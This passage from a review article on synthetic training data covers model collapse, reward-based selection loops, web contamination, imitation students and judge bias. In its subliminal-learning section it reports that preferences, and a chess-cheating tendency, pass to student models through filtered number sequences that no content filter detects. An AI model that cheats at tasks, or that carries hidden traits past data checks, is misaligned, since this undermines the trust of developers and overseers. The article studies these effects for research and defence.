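*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

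The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When round *i* adds its data, that data makes up only a fraction 1/*i* of the total, so its noise shifts the fitted line by 1/*i* as much, and squaring gives 1/*i*². If the dataset grows but stays entirely synthetic, each term is 1/*i* instead, and that sum has no limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of its value after the first round:

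| Rounds | Replace | Growing but all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

After 100 rounds of accumulation, the original data is only 1% of the total, yet it still keeps the error bounded, though the error ends up 64% higher than that of a model trained only on the original data. In the group's experiments with pictures of faces, the images produced with accumulation still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

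Developers can't keep training on ever more data, so in *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also tested a compromise in which the dataset grows but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. The error appeared to stabilize, although there was no proof that it must.

A model can also avoid collapse without training directly on any human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on each other's output. In its theory, a model collapses if there is a path to it from a model with no stable source of data. A student trained entirely on a generator's text avoids collapse if the generator's own data is stable. Most of the pipelines in earlier sections are closer to this case than to a closed loop, because their generators learned from a large body of human text.

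### What counts as collapse?

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read for *Position*. Under three of them, a model collapses if its average error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Four others concern the model's output, where variety shrinks toward zero, rare material disappears, distinct kinds of content blur together, or things appear that have no counterpart in the real data. Under the last, collapse means that additional data no longer helps as much as it used to.

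Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. An earlier group trained an image generator on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The group called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

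Schaeffer and colleagues found similar problems in the Shumailov group's work. In the bell curve theorem, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit only because the center drifts, though readers might attribute the growth to the vanishing tails. In an earlier version of the language model experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which isn't collapse under several of the eight definitions.

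They then asked which results apply to how leading companies pretrain models. They argued that computing power and datasets are growing, that filtering is improving, and that synthetic text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. Under those conditions, they expected no catastrophic rise in average error. They did expect models to lose some rare material, but could not say how much or how quickly.

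This is a reasonable reading of the evidence on average error. But several of the position paper's authors also produced the main results on accumulation, so they are partly assessing their own work. The proofs cover only average error, and the authors acknowledge that nobody had worked out how accumulation affects other kinds of collapse, including the loss of rare material, which worries them most. Their conditions also describe pretraining on the web. A company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own latest responses may come much closer to replacement.

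### How fast does it happen?

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take if sampling were the only source of error. The expected number of rounds before only one kind of output remains is proportional to

*D* × *H*,

where *D* is the number of samples per round and *H* is the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With datasets of trillions of tokens, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But this is the time until everything except one output has gone, and a rare phrase can disappear in the first round.

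Experiments often show visible damage within ten generations, which is hard to explain by such a slow process. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that image models soon began copying their training pictures, long before the variance had shrunk to almost nothing. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced some of the fastest losses of variety in language models to a software setting.

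Researchers can make an experiment repeatable by setting a seed, which fixes the random numbers that the software uses to choose tokens. (This seed is unrelated to the seeds that developers put in prompts.) In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, if a whole batch is given one seed, every request receives the same random numbers. A word that happens to get a favorable draw at one position then appears there in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning makes that word more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the same draw favors it again.

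Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on its own text for three generations and measured what fraction of four-word sequences in the output were unique. With a shared seed, this fraction started at about 0.98. It fell to 0.15 when they reused that seed in every generation, and a single phrase appeared in nearly every sample. The fraction was still 0.95 when they used a new shared seed in each generation, and it stayed above 0.99 when they used a separate seed for every request.

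Liu and Han found signs of the same seeding pattern in the data published by Kazdan and colleagues, where three quarters of the texts in one round occurred between 54 and 60 times each. They don't claim that the pattern accounts for that paper's conclusions. The seeding fault probably doesn't explain the original OPT-125m result, because ordinary beam search uses no random draws.

Using separate seeds did not prevent degradation. Of eight models tested this way, five drifted slowly, and their perplexity rose by at least a third and at most doubled over three generations. The other three became incoherent. One of them, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, eventually produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its samples, yet almost all of its four-word sequences were unique, so monitoring only that measure of variety would have missed the problem.

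### What selection changes

In these experiments, each model trained mostly on the previous one's output, with little or no selection for quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when someone picks the best outputs in every round. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures and lets them choose one to enlarge. The chosen pictures later became part of a public dataset.

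In their theory, the current model produces *K* candidates. A person or a reward model picks one, with a probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is the candidate's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two responses to *K*. The next model then learns to reproduce the picks exactly. As *K* grows, the probability *p* of a response *x* changes from round *t* to round *t* + 1 according to

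*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) = *p*_*t*(*x*) × e^*r*(*x*) / *Z*_*t*,

where *Z*_*t* is the average of e^*r* over the current model's responses. Since *Z*_*t* is the same for every response, the odds between two responses depend only on the difference in their rewards. If the difference is 1, the odds are multiplied by e, or about 2.72, in every round.

Suppose a model writes two types of response equally often, such as formal and informal letters, and the formal ones score one unit higher. The table shows how common formal letters become under three versions of the loop. In the last column, half of the training data in every round comes from the original mix.

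| Rounds | Odds, many candidates | Formal, many candidates | Formal, two candidates | Formal, many candidates and half original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 93% | 67% |

The model improves every round as measured by the reward, but after five rounds it has almost stopped writing informal letters, even if many people would have preferred one. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the variance of the exponentiated rewards, so the model keeps improving as long as its responses differ in score, and it ends up producing only the highest-scoring kind. Including original data in the training prevents this narrowing. The average reward is then lower than it would be without that data, but it stays above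 its starting level.

They also show that *t* rounds of this process give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the original model, so each additional round of selection is equivalent to weakening that penalty.

Best-of-N selects more strongly because it always keeps the top response. If the next model reproduces the selected responses exactly, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, since each of the four responses compared in the second round is already the best of four. Three rounds are equivalent to best-of-64. In the earlier example from Gans, where the reward model slightly overrates one rare, bad response, average quality would rise from 0.74 to 0.84 in the first round, then fall to 0.76 in the second and 0.54 in the third. A small *N* that is safe for one round may therefore be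 unsafe when a developer repeats the process with the same reward model.

Real student models don't reproduce their training data exactly, and Ferbach's group tested the theory only on artificial data and small images. In the image experiment, they used a classifier's confidence as the reward, and repeated training amplified the classifier's biases.

The theory also assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change as they see more of the model's output, and includes experiments on news text with GPT-2, an early language model. Preferences can then drift with the model, so approval scores might rise partly because people have gotten used to its output.

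### More than one reward function

Using several reward functions can preserve some variety even without human data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) extended Ferbach's theory to two rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Each time someone picks a response, they use *r*₁ with probability *q* and *r*₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update becomes

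*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) = *p*_*t*(*x*) × [*q* e^*r*₁(*x*) / *Z*₁ + (1 − *q*) e^*r*₂(*x*) / *Z*₂],

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the averages of e^*r*₁ and e^*r*₂ over the current responses.

The averages help preserve whichever type is becoming rare. Suppose *r*₁ favors formal letters and *r*₂ favors informal ones. If nearly all the letters are formal, most score badly under *r*₂, so the average *Z*₂ is small, and the few informal letters get a large boost whenever someone selects with *r*₂. In the ideal case, the share of formal letters settles at *q*.

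The proof assumes that both rewards have a maximum and a minimum, and that the model already produces responses that each reward rates highly. The two groups of top responses can't overlap, and each reward must score the other's group clearly lower. The share of responses outside both groups must shrink in every round. The main results also assume a very large number of candidates and a next model that copies the selected data exactly.

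If the rewards partly agree, the guarantee weakens. Falahati and colleagues measure this with a leakage factor, *κ*, which limits how much a reward can boost the wrong group relative to the right one. For equal leakage in both directions, the final share of the first group lies between

(*q* − *κ*)/(1 − *κ*) and *q*/(1 − *κ*).

If *κ* is 0.14, which corresponds to a gap of about two reward units, and *q* is 50%, the share ends up between 42% and 58%. If *q* is 10%, the lower limit drops to zero, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a preference held by a tenth of the people making the selections will survive.

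To use this method, a developer would have to choose at random whether to select on helpfulness, correctness or coherence each time. A weighted sum of these scores is a single reward function, and selecting on it repeatedly would favor a single kind of response. Even with random choice, only variety that at least one of the rewards favors would survive.

### How good does the filter have to be?

A verifier that makes mistakes can still improve the data over many rounds. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the accepted answers are correct. If each new model is as accurate as the answers it was trained on, and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the odds of a correct answer double every round and reach 32 to 1 after five.

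*Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) analyzes when verification can prevent collapse. It starts from the premise that recognizing a good example is usually easier than producing one, for both people and machines. Its theory covers a simple task in which the model and the verifier each separate two groups of data points with a straight boundary. This gives reason to expect that an imperfect verifier can be enough, but it doesn't establish how accurate a reward model that grades essays would need to be.

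*Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) examines how much curation is needed for a model to keep improving. Its analysis draws on boosting, which builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier predictors got wrong. In the paper's experiments with synthetic data, focusing labeling effort on the hardest examples likewise improved performance.

Systematic errors in a filter are more dangerous than random ones. In the example above, suppose the verifier always accepts one type of wrong answer, while still accepting only 80% of correct answers. The ratio of these wrong answers to correct ones then grows by 25% each round. If the wrong answers start out one hundredth as common as correct ones, they overtake them after 21 rounds. A fixed reward model that overrates confidently stated mistakes could have this effect, so a filter's overall accuracy isn't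 enough to tell whether repeated use is safe.

### Larger models and filtered loops

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested a closed loop on much larger models than the early studies used. They started with partly trained versions of the open OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The table shows the results when the model wrote without any opening text. The benchmark score is an average over six tests, and perplexity is measured on the original pretraining data.

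| Round | 7B benchmarks | 7B perplexity | 13B benchmarks | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The models also declined when they continued short passages from real documents. Across all versions, they lost between 0.9 and 2.2 benchmark points over three rounds. The decline was steady but much milder than in the small-model experiments, where models produced gibberish. To check whether further training itself caused the decline, the researchers trained the models on a billion tokens from a real corpus instead. The 7-billion-parameter model improved to 60.6, and the 13-billion-parameter model stayed at 65.3.

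The group also tried three filters on the 7-billion-parameter model for one round. They generated three times as much text as they needed and kept the most predictable, least predictable or middle third, judged by the model's own probabilities. Perplexity got worse with all three filters, and none raised the benchmark average above its starting point, though the most predictable and middle thirds left it almost unchanged, at 59.8 and 59.9. The group didn't try a reward model or a verifier, so the result is a reason for caution about self-filtering but provides little evidence about the pipelines in which NVIDIA and others use human ratings or answer keys.

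In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues built collapsebench, a tool that runs the whole cycle of generating data, curating it and training on it. They too found that accuracy consistently dropped in continued pretraining when the share of synthetic data was high. Realistic curation reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

Changing the training objective has also helped partially. *ForTIFAI* (2025) trained small Llama and Gemma models on their own text in six stages, using loss functions that account for the model's confidence in each token. These slowed the decline compared with ordinary training, but performance still fell with all of them.

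Code is a useful test because software can check some of its qualities objectively. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned code models on 5,000 of their own programs per round. They compared training with no review, with outside checks such as whether the code compiles, and with self-review, in which the model scored its own programs. Every version ended up worse than the model it started from.

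The outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. But a program can compile and still solve the wrong problem, so these checks are much weaker than good unit tests. Self-review sometimes looked effective at first but later stopped filtering. In the clearest case, the model gave its programs higher and higher scores while they solved fewer benchmark problems.

Song and colleagues explain this with a formula for the code that passes review:

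accepted share of a program = (its probability × its chance of acceptance) / overall acceptance rate.

If the reviewer accepts every program with the same probability, that probability cancels and the filter has no effect. A model that reviews its own work approaches this point as it learns to rate its usual output as good. An outside check doesn't change when the model does, so it can keep rejecting the same faults.

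*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. A small Gemma model was repeatedly trained on its own summaries of scientific articles, after a filter removed summaries with low ROUGE-L scores. The paper reports a 6.6% improvement over five generations, but this is measured from the score after the first round, which had dipped. The final score, 0.1746, is the same as the original model's. Without the filter, the score fell by 3.5%, and with a random filter it fell by 4.2%. The test used only 50 articles, so this is modest evidence that filtering prevented a decline, and it doesn't show that the model improved itself. The filter presumably compared the summaries with human-written abstracts, so it also added human information to the training process.

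NVIDIA's successive training rounds for Nemotron-4 340B produced better assistants, but they also introduced a stronger base model, answer keys and human ratings. The contrast with OLMo-2 suggests that repeated training on model output needs outside information to improve models. It doesn't show how much is needed, because no experiment here varied only the outside information.

### AI text already on the web

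Developers who never deliberately use synthetic data will still collect some from the web. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should assume any large web crawl contains an unknown amount of it. Usage figures don't establish how much. Schaeffer and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, around a thousandth of what humanity produces. That figure is old, and people never publish most of what a chatbot writes for them.

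Like the Midjourney users, people tend to post the model output they like and discard the rest, so what they publish isn't a random sample. Ferbach's theory may therefore describe web contamination better than the loops without selection do, with each website's audience acting as a different reward function.

*SynthSentry* screens a corpus for model-written text by comparing it with text from before chatbots became common. It compares vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much predictability estimates from several small language models differ. It could rank test corpora by how contaminated they were, even when the model-written text came from unfamiliar generators. But with a simple threshold, it flagged clean text about four times as often as intended until the researchers improved the calibration. In a small fine-tuning test, the contamination didn't measurably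 reduce accuracy, and removing too much text carried its own risk.

*Learning by Surprise* (2024) proposes a filter that doesn't require knowing who wrote a text. It keeps the documents that are hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that collapse comes from training on text the model already predicts well. In the paper's experiments, this worked at least as well as training on human data. But in the OLMo-2 results, keeping the least predictable third of the model's own text gave the lowest benchmark average of the three filters. That experiment was a closed loop, so the pool contained no human writing for the filter to select.

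Shumailov and colleagues expected companies that collected web text before chatbots became common to have an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies already have such collections, so they can go back to uncontaminated text. But a model can't learn about later events or new usage from an archive that ends in 2022. For those, developers still have to find human text on a web where it is increasingly mixed with the output of their own models.

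## What can a student model pick up that quality scores miss?

A reward model scores each response separately, so the score would be the same even if the dataset already held a thousand similar responses, and it can't reflect a pattern that only appears across many examples. The score also measures how good the generator's answer is, not what a student will learn from it. An LLM judge that later tests the student can miss the same things, and if it is related to the generator, it may score the student higher because its style is familiar.

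### Style without substance

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the students on roughly 87,000 conversations and answers, most of which people had already shared online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

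On tests with known answers, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered academic multiple-choice questions, factual questions and Python programming. Training on more imitation data didn't help. Some of the losses may come from a mismatch between conversational training data and short-answer tests, but that can't explain the errors in the students' ordinary answers. For example, when the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong.

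Quality filtering could hardly have prevented this, because ChatGPT's answers were generally good. The student learned the form that all the answers shared, but not the different knowledge behind each one. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. A student trained on 6,000 synthetic question-answer pairs modeled on the factual test quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

Later work with worked reasoning suggests that the 2023 conclusion was too broad. Written-out steps let a student learn a procedure as well as the look of a finished answer. Guha's group graded the *OpenThoughts* students against answer keys, so a confident tone couldn't raise their scores. The scores still depended on the choice of questions and generator, so the students were learning more than a tone. Base models had also improved since 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that a better base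 model helped far more than extra imitation data. Worked reasoning should help less with facts, since a student can't work out a date it never learned. Developers can measure what a student has gained by giving it tests with answer keys before and after fine-tuning, including some on subjects that the synthetic data doesn't cover.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard experiment, the researchers give the generator a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output with content other than numbers in the right format. They fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favorite animal.

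In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and here it was 1.

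A content filter has nothing to find in such data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the preference gets through. They averaged the change that the cat prompt makes to the generator's hidden state:

**v** = average of [**h**(with the cat prompt) − **h**(with a neutral prompt)].

This direction, **v**, makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it generates. Training a student to reproduce those numbers shifts its hidden state in nearly the same direction, so it comes to favor cats too. When the researchers removed **v** from the generator while it was writing, students trained on its numbers picked up almost none of the preference.

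How often the generator uses each number can carry part of the signal by itself. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the generator's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

**Does the transfer need a shared base model?** Cloud's group found that the preference passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank's explanation fits this, since different models represent the same concept in different directions. Tang's group later found weak transfer between different models. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did, and the median increase among those students.

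| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even 14% is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model. But it is much weaker without one, so using an unrelated generator is still a good precaution.

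Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

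Feng and colleagues showed that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them. With a separate rate for each, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. It also transferred strongly under full fine-tuning with 500,000 sequences, so LoRA isn't essential. They report each result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the results are better evidence that transfer can happen than that it usually does. But low-rank training and large synthetic datasets are both common, and the dependence on the system prompt offers little protection when a developer uses the same prompt in training and in the finished product.

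Skills and a tendency to cheat can pass to a student in the same way as harmless animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to count letters in phrases, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while answers from a generator without the letter-counting training produced no improvement in a similar test. In another experiment, a generator that cheated at a computer chess game wrote number sequences, and the student trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, but the chess student learned from the generator's probabilities for each token, which ordinary synthetic datasets don't include.

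A judge may also be able to pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number sequences per prompt. They measured how much a prompt about loving a certain animal raised each sequence's probability under the judge, then trained a student with DPO to prefer the sequence it raised most over the one it raised least. They trained a second student on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. When the judge instead chose between two sequences, as LLM judges normally do, the figures fell to 0% for cats and 12% for lions, the opposite of what a passed-on preference would produce. The results are a reason to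 be careful about how a judge selects data, but they aren't evidence that ordinary judging spreads hidden preferences.

Inspecting the dataset as a whole can reveal what no single example shows. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. SALVE first optimizes a set of vectors in place of a prompt, then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 20 runs on number sequences, 18 of the recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets that hadn't changed the student's preferences, so it can give a warning before training. But it may miss traits that no prompt can describe. For example, Dubiński's group found no system prompt that matched its student's letter counting.

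### Good answers that are too alike

Template collapse and repeated training can reduce variety even when every response deserves a high score. Different generators also produce similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and two Qwen models independently wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

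To measure this overlap, Jiang's group pooled 1,250 responses to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a response. The models therefore overlap but are far from interchangeable. Nobody has established what number to expect from 25 human writers.

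Reward models could make the problem worse by consistently preferring one of several equally good answers. To test how reward models treat such answers, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six leading reward models and four LLM judges. The scores matched the average human rating less closely when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

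The first result is partly arithmetic, because when answers differ less in quality, the reward model's errors account for more of the variation in scores. If quality and errors vary equally at first, halving the spread of quality lowers the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.45. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models are especially bad at judging similar answers. It still matters for selection, because the errors then largely determine which answer scores highest. If those errors always favor the same style, that style will dominate the dataset.

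A direct check is to label the main idea of each response and calculate the effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ *p* log *p*),

where *p* is the share of responses with each idea. Ten equally common ideas give 10, while a 90–10 split between two ideas gives only 1.4. The result depends on what is counted. For Schaeffer's 750 metaphors about time, it was 6.2 when the group counted every comparison, but 1.9 for the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor. The other responses had mostly listed several options.

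Measures based on embeddings are easier to automate but can be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling the models to write as a poet raised the effective rank of the embeddings, an estimate of how many dimensions they spread across, from 44 to 120, though it hardly changed the number of ideas in the models' metaphors. A developer who checked only the embeddings could have mistaken more varied wording for more varied content.

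### When the judge is related to the generator

Developers often use one strong model to write training data and the same model, or a closely related one, to judge the student. The judge may then score the student higher for resembling the generator, which makes the synthetic data look more useful than it is. Researchers call this preference leakage.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, and the three generators then judged the resulting students against each other. If a student's win rate is *a* according to its own generator and *b* according to the other student's generator, the bias in its favor is

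(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

The leakage score for a pair of judges averages this bias over the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the student, the score was 23.6%, roughly what would result if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gave that student 38%.

The score fell when the generator and the judge were less closely related:

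| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from pairing GPT models with Gemini models. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, at −0.1% with the Mistral student and 1.7% with a Qwen student. Both pairs that included Gemini had high scores, so Gemini may simply have had different preferences from the other two. The score also doesn't show which judge is biased. If GPT-4o were fair and rated the two students equally, while Gemini gave its own student a win rate of 70%, the score would be about 21%.

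Part of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When the generators only chose between responses for DPO, the score was 5.2%, far lower than with supervised fine-tuning on their text.

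Judges may also favor their own answers, but this related bias, called **self-preference**, is harder to establish than early studies suggested. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Judges also make more mistakes on difficult comparisons, and some of those mistakes favor their own answers by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four prominent studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on difficult comparisons. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and for how strict each judge was, although labels naming the supposed author did affect the scores.

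A better method is to compare how different judges rate the same answer, so that its quality can't explain the difference. Even then, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed very little of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also gave extra support to other models from their own family. About 61% of that support disappeared once the analysis accounted for how probable each answer was under the judge, so judges seem to favor text that resembles what they would write.

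Developers can check for leakage by adding a judge from a family unrelated to any generator or student. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) includes such a control judge and flags a bias only if the related judge's scores differ clearly from the control's in the expected direction. Human-labeled comparisons can also help correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3 by using a separate set of examples to adjust GPT-4's judgments. A prompt intended to reduce the bias did not help.

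Leakage probably doesn't distort Mehri's comparison of filtered and random examples much. The generator and the judge both came from OpenAI, but the same generator wrote both sets, so any bias toward its writing should mostly cancel out. The risk is much greater when comparing synthetic with human-written data, because only the student trained on synthetic data has learned to write like a model related to the judge.
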